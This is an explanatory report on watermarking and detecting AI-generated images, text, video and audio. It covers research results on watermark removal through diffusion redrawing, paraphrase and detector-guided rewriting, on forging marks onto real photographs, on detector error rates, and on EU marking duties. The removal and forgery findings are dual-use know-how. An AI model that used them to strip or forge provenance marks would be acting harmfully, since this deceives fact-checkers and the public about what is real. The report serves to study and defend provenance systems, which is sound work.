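A diffusion model can remove a watermark by adding noise to a picture and then redrawing it from what is left, with a result that looks much the same. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) explains why a watermark that survives compression may not survive this process. The watermark is far fainter than the visible content, so the noise obscures it first. As the model adds more noise, less information about the hidden message remains, until no decoder can recover it.

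People can also remove a watermark without meaning to, for example by asking an AI editor to move a chair or change a background. A hosted service that marks its output will add a new mark to the edited picture, but an old open-weight model on a home computer may leave it with none.

Cao and colleagues compared several methods of deliberate removal. None of them required access to the detector or any knowledge of how the watermark worked. The quality score combines five automatic measures, and higher is better:

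| Treatment | Message bits read correctly | Quality score | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | – | – |
| Noise, blur, compression, contrast or brightness | 90–95% | – | – |
| Rebuilding with a small compression network | 80% | 3.4 | Up to 1 second |
| Redrawing with a diffusion model | 79% | 3.8 | Up to 1 second |
| Slower, more controlled redrawing | 65% | 3.3 | 5–10 seconds |
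| UnMarker | 92% | 3.0 | Over 700 seconds |
| MarkNull | 53% | 3.9 | 5–10 seconds |
| MarkNull, fast version | 57% | 3.9 | 0.5 seconds |

MarkNull, the researchers' own method, came closest to erasing the messages. It relies on a public image model, which was Stable Diffusion 1.5 in these tests. An old open-weight model can therefore help strip marks from newer pictures as well as produce unmarked ones. MarkNull's fast version needs about 6 GB of graphics memory, which many home computers have.

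The 53% average slightly overstates how thorough MarkNull was. For two watermarks, it pushed accuracy down to about 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had flipped some bits instead of scrambling them, and a detector can look for that too. The results were on average 7 percentage points above or below guessing, rather than the 3 points implied by the 53% average.

Partial erasure can still leave a usable mark. After the MarkNull attack, a decoder still correctly read 65% of the bits of VINE, a watermark designed to withstand AI editing. If the message were 100 bits long, about one in 570 unmarked pictures would match at least 65 bits by chance, so a detector that knew the message could still flag many of the attacked pictures. The ninth watermark, Tree-Ring, carries no message to decode. MarkNull reduced its detection rate from 100% to 43%, at a 1% false positive rate.

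In Cao and colleagues' comparison, UnMarker took more than ten minutes per picture and left most of the watermark messages readable, although the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* announced that the tool could remove any AI image watermark.

It did succeed against SynthID, though. Cao and colleagues tried each method on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 and checked the results through Gemini, Google's chatbot. Every method succeeded on all 20 except rebuilding with a small compression network, which failed on all 20. That failure fits Google's account, since Gowal and colleagues had specifically prepared the watermark for weak attacks of that kind.

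That result is serious for the most widely used image watermark, but it comes from a small test. A method that worked 86% of the time would still score 20 out of 20 about 5% of the time. Gemini's detector has also been unreliable. Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* (2026) found that it repeated the first file's result when users uploaded new files in the same chat. Google said in July that it had fixed the problem. If testers checked several pictures in one chat, an error like that could make mixed results look all-or-nothing. Repeating the test with direct access to the detector would settle the matter.

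It is also unclear how good the pictures look to people after the marks are removed, because the quality scores come from automatic measures of the kind Google found unreliable.

### Paraphrase and translation

The green-list passage from earlier had 130 green tokens out of 200, which gave z ≈ 4.2. Suppose someone replaces the second half with their own writing. The remaining 100 marked tokens include about 65 green ones, and the 100 new tokens include about 50 by chance. The total is 115, so

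z = (115 − 100) / √50 ≈ 2.1

A detector with a threshold of 4 misses the passage. Lowering the threshold to 2.1 would catch it but also flag nearly 2% of unmarked passages.

Scattered replacements weaken the mark more than replacing the same number of tokens in a single block. Each token's list depends on the token before it, so replacing one word also disrupts the test for the next. If each token has a 50% chance of being replaced, only about a quarter of the original pairs remain intact. The count falls to about 108 and z to about 1.1. The mark is easier to detect after editing in longer texts. A passage of about 710 tokens would still reach a z of 4 with half the text replaced in one block.

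Translation replaces nearly every token, so the number of "green" tokens, the ones the watermark favours, should fall close to the level expected by chance. Some newer watermarks choose which words to favour based on the meaning of the preceding text, which paraphrase and translation are meant to preserve.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested two watermarks of this newer kind, SIR and Adaptive, alongside green lists. They produced 270 marked texts with the language model Llama-3.1-70B and had software rewrite them repeatedly. Volunteers then compared up to 20 successful rewrites of each type with the originals. The figures "after review" count only rewrites that the volunteers considered at least as good:

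| Watermark | Removed by rewriting single sentences | After review | Removed by rewriting the whole text | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | 57% | 20% | 44% | 18% |
| SIR | 75% | 49% | 46% | 14% |
| Adaptive | 19% | 8% | 45% | 18% |

Removing a text watermark was therefore fairly easy only if the remover accepted worse writing. Removal could also be slow. One method of rewriting whole texts took 213 seconds per round, so the full 100 rounds would take almost six hours.

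These figures probably understate what someone could do now. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, rewrote the sentences, and people can now use far better models for free. But the ten volunteers who judged the quality were not language experts, so they may have missed some damage to the style.

Gemini uses the SynthID-Text watermark, and Claude uses a modified version of it. *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* (Omidi, Dong and Wang) reports an attack that breaks SynthID-Text completely without access to its internal workings. The proof concerns detectors that take a simple average of the token scores. A detector that weights the scores differently might resist the attack better.

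### Using a detector as a guide

An attacker who can check each rewrite for the watermark knows when to stop. Harel-Canada and colleagues estimated how much this helps by finding the lowest watermark score in each series of rewrites. Across all three watermarks and seven types of rewriting, an attacker who stopped at that point would have succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 26% for one who finished the series. For green lists and single-sentence rewriting, the rates were 89% and 57%. These figures don't take text quality into account.

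The same applies to pictures. *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) describes an attack that redraws the picture, using a watermark decoder's responses to target the hidden message directly.

In its response to the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice, Google warned that attackers could use public detectors to probe watermarks, especially if the detectors also reported confidence levels. It proposed that they return only "Detected" or "Not Detected". Google also argued that secret, proprietary techniques are harder to analyse than open ones.

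If members of the public cannot use a detector, the marks it reads are of little use to them. Anyone who saw the McConnell picture could check it through Gemini or OpenAI's verification tool. The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* requires public detectors for pictures, audio and video that the public may see, and allows restricted ones for free-form text. It encourages providers to limit how often people can query a detector, but guarantees unlimited free access to groups such as journalists, researchers and regulators. To get around such a limit, an attacker would need to pass as a member of one of these groups or spread queries over many accounts.

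Rate limits work only if the provider hosts the detector. If the provider publishes it as a program, anyone can run it as often as they like, and Gowal and colleagues consider marks particularly easy to remove then.

### The argument that strong watermarks are impossible

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that better engineering cannot solve this problem. They call a watermark "strong" if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality. A "weak" watermark only has to survive a defined set of changes, such as small edits. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if an attacker has two things:

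- a way to judge whether an altered answer is still as good as the original
- a way to make small random changes that often preserve quality and, over many steps, can lead to any other good answer.

To remove a watermark, the attacker repeatedly changes the answer, keeping each change that does not lower its quality. A watermark can cover only a small share of all possible good answers, or it would often flag text that people wrote themselves. After enough steps, the attacker has in effect picked a good answer at random, which probably falls outside that share whatever the secret key is.

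Someone removing a mark can also change the text's meaning. A student who wants to hide that AI wrote an essay, for example, needs only another essay that would get the same grade.

The time the attack takes is proportional to 1/(1 − g), where g is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how slowly the changes lead away from the starting text. This factor is 10 when g is 0.9 and 10,000 when g is 0.9999. With a factor that large, the attack may be impractical even though the theorem still holds.

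Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on text from Llama-2-7B that carried one of three watermarks. For the green-list watermark, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, just under the level that 5% of unmarked texts exceed. GPT-4 rated the original texts only slightly better than the attacked versions.

Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested whether the two assumptions hold in practice. They asked language models which of two possible starting texts an edited text had come from. Even after as many as 1,000 word changes, the models between them got all 4,555 cases right, so the edits had not produced anything close to a random answer. The automatic judges of quality were also poor. The best scored 77% on F1, a standard measure of agreement with people, and its mistakes would add up over hundreds of steps.

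The assumption that small steps can reach every good answer is also doubtful. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* a little at a time. Partway through, the story would become incoherent, so an attacker who rejected every drop in quality could never get past that point.

These are good reasons to doubt that the proof describes real attacks, but weaker reasons to trust watermarks. An attacker only needs to reach an answer with a low enough score, not a random one. Rewriting sentences removed more than half of the green-list watermarks, even though every text was still recognisable. Harel-Canada and colleagues' headline success rate of 10% after human review is an average over seven types of rewriting, some of them nearly useless. An attacker who used the best type for each watermark would have succeeded between 18% and 49% of the time.

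As Zhang and colleagues predicted, both assumptions also become easier to meet as models improve. Better models judge quality more accurately and can make larger changes without spoiling the text.

Both papers assume that the attacker has no unmarked model as good as the marked one, since anyone who did could use it to generate a fresh answer. For ordinary prose, this assumption may matter more than the theorem, because many unmarked open-weight models can already write a good enough school essay or fake product review.

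### Making a real picture look fake

Suppose a photographer takes a genuine picture of police beating a protester. Someone who wants to discredit it adds an AI watermark to a copy and circulates it. People who check the copy with an apparently reliable tool get the result that AI made the picture.

The University of Maryland's *Watermarks Aren’t the Silver Bullet for AI Misinformation* describes a team that destroyed watermarks in images and inserted fake ones. In 2026 a software developer claimed to be able to do both with SynthID, Google's watermarking system. Google denied it, and Weatherbed (2026), in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, answered "Kind of, but not really."

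A forger may be able to put a genuine watermark on a real photograph just by making a trivial change to it in an AI editor. The same edit can add an accurate but misleading credential. Unlike a signed edit history, a simple watermark cannot show how small the change was.

Forgery may be worse than removal because it makes the presence of a watermark less reliable as evidence that a picture is AI-generated. The absence of a watermark already proves little. Suppose a fact-checker examines 1,000 disputed pictures, 100 of which carry an AI watermark. If attackers remove 50 of those marks, the detector flags the remaining 50 pictures, all correctly. If forgers instead add the mark to 50 real photographs, the detector flags 150 pictures, including 50 real ones that the fact-checker has no way to tell from the rest.

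On the other hand, forgery takes effort for each picture, and a victim can sometimes disprove it. The photographer may still have the original file, or a camera credential that matches it. But far fewer people may see the correction than saw the accusation.

Google warned about a related trick with metadata, in which someone could place a deepfake over a real, signed photograph and keep the old record so that the result still looks "verified". A proper check would catch this because the hash would no longer match the image. The danger comes from websites that display a record without checking it.

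### Defences and their costs

Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that Google aims to make attacks as difficult and expensive as it can. One of its defences against forgery is to make the watermark depend on the picture, so that a pattern copied from one picture does not work on another.

A provider can also keep a fingerprint of every picture it generates and accept a watermark as genuine only if the marked picture matches one of them. This would expose the forged police photograph, unless the forger had used the provider's own editor. But storage costs and false matches increase as fingerprints accumulate, and if the provider deletes old fingerprints to limit both, it can no longer verify the watermarks on old pictures.

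Signed metadata is much harder to forge than a watermark, because a forger needs the secret key. Using both together has limited benefits. A checker can't tell an AI-generated picture that has lost its metadata from a real photograph with a forged watermark, since both have a watermark and no signature. Against removal, using both mainly helps when one mark is lost by accident. A deliberate attacker still has to defeat the watermark, but deleting the metadata as well takes almost no extra work.

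Making a watermark stronger usually makes it more visible. In Google's comparison with its own method, StegaStamp was among the most robust to noise and compression but left the most visible flaws. Researchers have had some success with other designs. *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026) surveys watermarks that use diffusion models to resist redrawing, including VINE. In Cao and colleagues' tests, VINE kept more than 90% of its bits intact after light redrawing but did not survive stronger redrawing methods.

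Providers can update a detector whenever they learn of a new attack, but they cannot change the watermarks in pictures that are already online, so a weakness in an early version of the watermark stays in every picture that carries it.

### Rules against removal

Companies that sign the Code may not supply, promote or advertise tools "whose purpose is to circumvent the machine-readable markings" on AI content. But the rule binds only signatories, and a company that sells watermark removal has little reason to sign. It also depends on a tool's purpose, so it does not cover a general image editor that happens to erase watermarks.

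Signatories must include a ban on deliberately removing metadata marks in their terms or documentation, but the ban does not cover watermarks. It has exceptions for legitimate purposes such as security audits, research and keeping the metadata accurate after an edit. According to the Code, signatories cannot guarantee that others will comply. A hosted service can at least close the account of someone who breaks its terms.

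Free and open-source releases need only a note in the documentation, because a stricter rule would conflict with their licences. For example, a ban on removing one part of Mage-Flow would take away some of the freedom that its MIT licence gives.

Google wanted the Code to drop the rule on terms. It pointed out that a company building its own product on someone else's model may have good reasons to replace the original marks with its own, and that the AI Act already makes such a company responsible for marking its output. This is a fair point about businesses, but it does not apply to individuals who remove a mark before posting a picture, because the marking duty falls on providers.

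### If only determined people remove marks

In TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*, Tom Goldstein, one of the inventors of the green-list watermark, describes watermarking as harm reduction that catches the less sophisticated fakes. He considers it acceptable for a system to "only detect some things". Soheil Feizi, whose team broke the watermarks, replies that people may have to get used to being unable to flag AI images reliably.

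Despite their theorem, Zhang and colleagues partly agree with Goldstein. They expect weak watermarks to help keep AI output out of training data and to make cheating and misinformation less convenient. These uses depend on many people having no reason to remove the watermarks. By spring 2026, people had made more than 100 billion images and videos with Google's tools, according to Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026).

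How much watermarks help against deception depends on who makes the fakes that people see. Suppose marked services produce 1,000 deceptive pictures, and the makers of 50 remove the watermark. A detector can still identify 95% of the pictures. But if each of those 50 reaches 100,000 people and each of the others reaches 1,000, the pictures it can identify account for only 16% of the views. Prominent fakes don't always come from experts, though, and the McConnell hoax spread widely with its watermark intact.

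## Can AI content that was never marked be detected?

Fact-checkers could identify the fake picture of Mitch McConnell because it carried Google's watermark. A similar picture from an old copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 might carry no mark at all. Forensic detection can sometimes identify such content from traces left by the generation process. It works best on unaltered files from models that the detector's makers have already studied. It is much weaker on compressed, edited or reposted content, and it sometimes mistakes real photographs and human writing for AI output.

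### Traces in pictures, video and sound

Most forensic detectors are trained classifiers. Developers train a neural network on many real and AI-generated images until it can tell them apart, without specifying which differences it should use. Video detectors can analyze single frames or check for unnatural changes between frames. Audio detectors analyze features of the sound, such as formants, the resonances of a speaker's vocal tract.

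A classifier can also learn a shortcut that has nothing to do with AI. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) examined Chameleon, a collection of web images that researchers often use to test detectors. Every real image in it is 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 AI-generated images is. A program that checked only the width would score almost perfectly.

Other detectors look for the trace of one component. In Stable Diffusion and similar models, the decoder that produces the final pixels has a matching encoder, which can compress the finished picture again. If someone compresses and decodes a generated picture a second time, it barely changes, because it already came out of that decoder. A photograph usually changes more. Pandey measures the change with

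score = −log(1 − cos(φ(v), φ(R(v))))

where v is the picture, R(v) is the copy, and φ is a list of numbers that a vision model produces to describe each. The cosine is close to 1 when the two descriptions nearly match, so a high score suggests that the picture is AI-generated. This method doesn't need any AI-generated pictures for training.

General-purpose models such as Gemini can also judge whether a picture is AI-generated, partly by using knowledge about the world. In one test, Kimi-K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire. Its stated reasons were that the letters and flames were irregular and that the sign had survived the wildfire. Such knowledge can help a fact-checker, but it is no use for judging a picture of an ordinary street scene.

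### From test collections to social media

That test comes from Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*. They collected 600 realistic AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. Reviewers checked the evidence for each fake, such as the creator's admission or the original photograph. They then tested 24 detectors on the images, after cropping out captions and other surrounding material:

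| Type of detector | AI images caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (average of 10) | 28% | 12% |
| Multimodal models specialised in forensics (average of 6) | 39% | 18% |
| General-purpose multimodal models (average of 8) | 52% | 6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best overall | 60% | 2% |

One classifier, PE-518, had a balanced accuracy of 95% across eight other collections but 61% on the new one. Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on AI images and on real ones, so guessing gives 50%. All ten classifiers also became worse at ranking AI images above photographs, so a different threshold would not have solved the problem.

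The collection is probably harder than a random sample of AI images, because it leaves out obviously stylised artwork and includes small edits. Even small edits can matter a great deal. In one case, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared. None of the 24 detectors both accepted the original and rejected the edited version. Yu and colleagues could pair 20 edited pictures with their originals, and for 17 of those pairs, most detectors accepted both images.

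Ordinary file handling also weakens the traces. In Pandey's tests, resizing a picture once and saving it again as a JPEG, or blurring it slightly, cut the trained detectors' detection rates by 19 to 27 percentage points.

Results for video are worse. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other major events. They used nine generators to make 16,056 fakes, each starting from the first frame of a real clip. Seven conventional detectors had AUC scores between 68% and 99% on earlier public tests. On the new fakes, their average ranged from 44% to 57%, depending on the generator, which is too close to guessing (50%) to be of much use. The earlier tests used different videos, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

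Liang and colleagues also simulated sharing on social media. Existing multimodal models fine-tuned to detect AI-generated video caught an average of 46% of the fakes before the simulated sharing and 1.4% after.

Audio researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the threshold where it misses fakes as often as it wrongly flags real recordings. *Multi-Task Transformer for Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection via Formant Modeling* (2026) reports a rate of 4% for its detector on clean speech from a standard benchmark, 17% on recordings from the internet, and between 22% and 41% after various kinds of compression. Training the detector on altered recordings, which its developers had not done, might have helped.

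But training detectors on compressed speech can make them less accurate. Some speech generators contain neural codecs, programs that compress sound with a neural network, and phone or messaging services may use the same codecs for genuine calls. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that detectors trained this way learned to associate codec traces with fakes. When the training combined several codecs, the error rate on unaltered internet recordings rose from 8% to 18%.

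### How predictable is the text?

Text has no pixels or sound waves to examine, so some detectors measure how predictable it is to a language model. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ))

where p(xₜ) is the probability that the model gives the token at position t. AI-generated text often has low perplexity because models tend to choose likely words. So does formulaic human writing. Binoculars, a detector that needs no training on labelled examples, tries to correct for this by comparing the text's perplexity with a second measure based on the predictions of two language models.

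Pangram, a commercial detector, is a classifier trained on human texts paired with closely matching AI-generated texts, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). This pairing should stop the classifier from relying on differences in topic.

Commercial text detectors can be very accurate in favourable conditions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions of Pangram and GPTZero available in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. Neither detector flagged any of 495 human passages as AI-written. Of 297 passages that AI models had written from a simple prompt, Pangram caught all and GPTZero missed two. But when the models imitated a particular author after reading five samples, each detector missed about 10% of the passages overall and about a quarter of the scientific ones.

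Detectors can miss much more AI text when it comes from a new model. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 language models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on each company's earlier models and tested them on its next one, at a 1% false positive rate. The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites from 18 of the 20 models tested, but only 27% from GPT-5 and 4% from Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta.

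Nakajima and Mizuno also tested the same version of Pangram that Epoch AI had used. It wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but missed 6.5% of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 and 80% of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer. Rewritten abstracts are harder to detect than text generated from a simple prompt, because the content starts out human. Pangram retired this version at the end of September, so its current one may do better.

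People can also use software to make AI-generated text look more human. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram gave high scores to AI versions of academic texts, but that these high scores largely disappeared after the texts were run through such software.

### Human writers whom detectors flag

The best-known evidence of bias comes from early detectors. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that seven of them flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers, but almost none of a set of essays by American eighth-graders. The essays that all seven flagged had especially low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their wording, which suggests that the detectors were penalising limited vocabulary.

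Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. They also tested versions that professional editors had corrected:

| Detector | Original manuscripts wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank, a simple predictability test | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa, an early classifier | 93% | 94% |
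| Fast-DetectGPT | 25% | 32% |
| MAGE | 17% | 8% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing changed the detectors' results, in opposite directions for some, even though the author and content stayed the same. The study included no native speakers' manuscripts, so it cannot show how much worse non-native writers fare. One of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the texts. Binoculars' near-zero rate is also less impressive because, in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, it missed more than two-thirds of every model's rewrites, even at a 1% false positive rate.

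There is less evidence about autistic writers. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through an AI detector. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The difference was statistically significant, but posting in an autism forum is only a rough indicator that someone is autistic, and the detector dates from 2019.

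Newer commercial detectors wrongly flag human writing as AI-generated far less often, but their error rates can differ between kinds of writing. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 10% of the human fiction in Epoch AI's test and about 1% of the blog posts and scientific passages. Chicago Booth reports that three leading commercial detectors were less accurate on passages under 50 words. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) recommends against basing any decision about a person only on a detector's result for a short text.

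### One million images

Suppose a platform checks one million images, of which 5%, or 50,000, are AI-made. A detector that catches 90% of them produces 45,000 correct flags. If it also flags 5% of the other 950,000 images, it adds 47,500 false flags. More than half of the flagged images are therefore not AI-made.

Applying the rates that Yu and colleagues measured to the same million images gives:

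| Detector | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 45,000 | 47,500 | 49% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 30,000 | 14,900 | 67% |
| PE-518 | 11,400 | 16,300 | 41% |

Most AI images on a platform may be easier to detect than those in the test. Gemini's false-positive rate is also uncertain, because it is based on only 10 mistakes on 638 photographs.

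A platform could reasonably use the first detector to decide which images people should check. Reviewers would look at 92,500 images instead of a million, and about half would be AI-made instead of one in twenty. A company collecting photographs to train a model could also discard every image the detector flags, if it can accept losing 5% of its real photographs.

Researchers can tolerate errors when they only want to know how common AI content is, provided that they know the error rates:

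AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Here that gives (9.25% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 5%, the correct answer. But if the detector caught only 60% of AI images in practice, it would flag 7.75% of all images, and the same calculation would give 3.2%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses text detectors to estimate AI's share of the web. Its researchers first tested five detectors and dropped one that caught only 0.5% of AI text in languages other than English.

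The same error rates are too high for automatic labels, takedowns or punishments. Even a notice of suspected AI content, which China requires platforms to add in some cases, would appear on 47,500 real images. A photographer could lose credibility because of such a notice and would have no way to show which trace the detector had misread.

Screening text is sometimes more defensible. In 2026, NeurIPS, a major AI conference, used the detector Pangram to check every submission to one track and rejected 178 of them without review. Those were 18.4% of the total, which implies about 970 submissions. At the false-flag rate Nakajima and Mizuno found, 1 in 5,000, the expected number of false accusations would be less than one. At a rate of 1%, it would be almost ten. However, Nakajima and Mizuno's rate comes from published abstracts and may not hold for other writing.

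A detector's false positive rate also depends on which labels and confidence levels count as a detection. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays written before ChatGPT. GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted essays it labelled "mixed" and accepted less confident results.

A second detector does not always confirm the first one's result. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that, of 500 articles Pangram had labelled as AI-generated, GPTZero labelled 108 as human.

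### Searching an operator's own records

A company that runs a model on its own servers can avoid much of this guesswork by searching its logs or fingerprints of past output. This works for old models too, but only for output the company recorded. The 2025 image service, for example, cannot fingerprint its pictures from that year unless it kept copies.

A word-for-word match on a long essay is strong evidence that the service produced those words, but a match on "Thank you for your email" means very little. Paraphrasing can prevent an exact match. Someone could also paste in another person's essay and ask the chatbot to repeat it, which would put human writing in the log as the chatbot's output. The log's date could reveal this if the original had appeared elsewhere earlier.

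Keeping better records reduces privacy. The Code of Practice requires companies to delete logged output once it has served its purpose. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days cannot use them to check a picture that resurfaces a year later.

As Casper and colleagues note, nobody can centrally monitor the use of open-weight models, so these records miss whatever people generate at home. A company that runs Mage-Flow on its own servers could keep records, but only of its own customers' output.

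### Tracing content to a known open model

Open weights have one advantage for detection, because anyone can run the model to generate examples for training a detector, or use its decoder to look for traces. They can do this even if the model is years old and its maker has lost interest in it.

In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, detectors trained on Meta's earlier models caught 4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, while a detector trained on Muse-Glimmer itself caught 97%. But someone checking a text rarely knows which model may have written it. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran separate detectors for all 23 models, the false alarms added up, and 12% of human abstracts were flagged by at least one detector. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

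For pictures, Pandey tested whether a decoder could recognise its own output. The table shows detection at a 5% false positive rate, with 200 uncompressed images from each model:

| Images from | Exact decoder | Near-identical decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 99.5% | 21% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99% | 26% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95% | 16% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100% | 7% |

Pandey came across the Stable Diffusion XL result by accident. Pandey first tried one published version of the model's decoder, which detected only 7% of the images, then found a second version in the official files that detected them all. When Pandey prepared the real comparison photographs differently, the near-identical decoders detected between 16.5% and 42% of the images, far fewer than the exact decoders did.

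The effect of modifying a model therefore depends on which part changes. If the illustrator fine-tunes only the main network, the decoder stays the same and its trace should remain, but the trace would identify only a family of models, not the illustrator's version. If someone fine-tunes or replaces the decoder, an investigator needs the new decoder. Language models have no such separate decoder. Nakajima and Mizuno found that detectors transferred poorly between models with different vocabularies, so fine-tuning that changes a model's word choice may also hide its output from detectors. They tested only official releases, not modified copies.

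A decoder's trace also doesn't prove that AI invented the scene. Real photographs acquire the trace if software passes them through the same encoder and decoder, and one of Pandey's detectors flagged 98% of such copies. The trace doesn't reliably survive sharing either. Pandey tried eight decoders, and none detected more than 37% of the AI images in Chameleon, which come from the web.

### Has detection matured since June 2026?

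In June, the Code's drafters judged forensic detection too immature to satisfy Article 50(2). They kept it as an optional way for providers to find output from their own systems after someone has removed the marks.

Detectors have improved since then. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) presents a detector with a balanced accuracy of 93.7% across 24 collections of images, compared with at most 88.0% for earlier methods. If it made errors equally often on real and AI images, it would still wrongly flag about 60,000 real images in the example of one million. PE-518 had an even higher average on eight collections but fell to 61% on images that had circulated as evidence, so a high score on existing collections does not prove that a detector works in the field.

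Detectors for long, unedited text now come closer to the standard, because the best ones very rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. But the share of AI text they miss depends too heavily on the model and on how people use it. For images and video, the tests published since August support the drafters' judgement, particularly on robustness.

The case for detection is stronger when a provider is looking for its own output. The provider of the 2025 image service knows which decoder it runs and can generate as many training examples as it wants, so it could offer a forensic check for pictures that have lost their marks. This would work best on files that nobody has resized or compressed. The Code's rule that results should show their basis also covers forensic checks, so that users don't mistake a statistical judgement for a signed record.

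## Who must mark when a model passes through several hands?

Who has to add a mark matters because forensic detection cannot reliably make up for a missing one. In the EU, the company that offers the finished app must normally add it, even if others made and modified the model inside. The AI Act places no marking duty on people who publish only weights, private users or social platforms. California's law may also cover people who publish weights, while China and India require more of platforms. If someone runs an old model at home and posts a fake video for fun, the AI Act may not oblige anyone to mark or label it.

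### One advertisement, five parties

Suppose a developer published the weights of an image model in 2024. A hobbyist fine-tuned the model on photographs of city streets and uploaded the new weights. A company built an app on the hobbyist's version and added software that turns the model's pictures into short videos. An advertising agency now uses the app to make a realistic video of a famous actor walking through Lisbon and posts it on a social platform.

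The developer has no duty under Article 50, which covers systems, not models alone. If it also ran a public website where people could try the model, it would be the provider of that system and would have to mark the pictures made there. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category for the most powerful models, must reduce those risks under another part of the Act. The European Commission accepts marking as one possible measure, but an image model from 2024 is unlikely to be in this category.

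The hobbyist has no marking duty for uploading the fine-tuned weights. A company that modifies a system and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system, but the hobbyist only modified and published a model. If the hobbyist also put up a web page where visitors could generate pictures, that would be a system, and the hobbyist would have to mark its output even if the page were free.

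The hobbyist can also use the model for fun without labelling the results. This exemption covers deepfakes that people post on social media in a personal capacity, as well as those they keep private. It ends when the activity becomes professional, which includes anything that regularly earns the person money. A hobbyist who sold fake celebrity photographs every month would have to label them.

The app company is the provider of the system that made the video, so it has to mark the video and give people a way to detect the mark. It keeps this responsibility even if it relies on the model developer's marking. If the 2024 weights had contained a watermark and the hobbyist's fine-tuning had erased it, the company would still have to mark its videos. A company that relies on someone else's detector must make sure the detector meets the legal requirements.

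The agency is a deployer. Its video shows a real person in a real city and could pass as authentic, so the agency must label it as a deepfake. Viewers must be able to notice the label when they first see the video. The agency should also take reasonable steps to keep the label visible when others distribute the video, for instance through its contracts with them. The duty falls on the agency, not on its employees or freelancers who work under its control. A client that only ordered the advertisement has no duty either, unless it controlled whether and how the agency used AI.

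The agency doesn't have to preserve the machine-readable mark. Article 50(2) binds providers, so the agency doesn't breach it if its editing software drops the metadata. Deliberately removing the mark, however, may break the app's terms of use.

The platform only carries the video, so it is neither a provider nor a deployer. The European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require them to. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, can require the largest platforms to reduce risks from deepfakes. A platform that offers its own video generator is the provider of that generator and must mark the generator's output.

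### Weights published with ready-to-run software

Many developers publish weights together with a program that runs them, and it is unclear when such a package becomes an AI system. The European Commission exempts only open-source components, including models, that "do not constitute in themselves (in part or in whole) an AI system".

The words "in part" are confusing. Every image model is part of some image generator, so a literal reading would leave almost no model exempt. The Commission almost certainly didn't mean that, because it lists models among the components that the exemption covers.

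According to the AI Act's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, a model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. On that view, a download that opens a window with a text box and a "Generate" button is a system, and its publisher must make it mark the pictures it generates. Weights with a few lines of sample code on the download page are probably still a model. A folder containing weights and a script that users run by typing a command is somewhere in between.

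A publisher of such a package could resolve the doubt by adding a watermarking step to the program and turning it on by default. But the same distinction gives the publisher a reason to remove the program and publish only the weights. Users would then have to find their own software, which might not mark anything.

Many people already run image models by combining weights from one publisher with a general program from another, such as ComfyUI, which can load many different models. Neither publisher has released a complete image generator.

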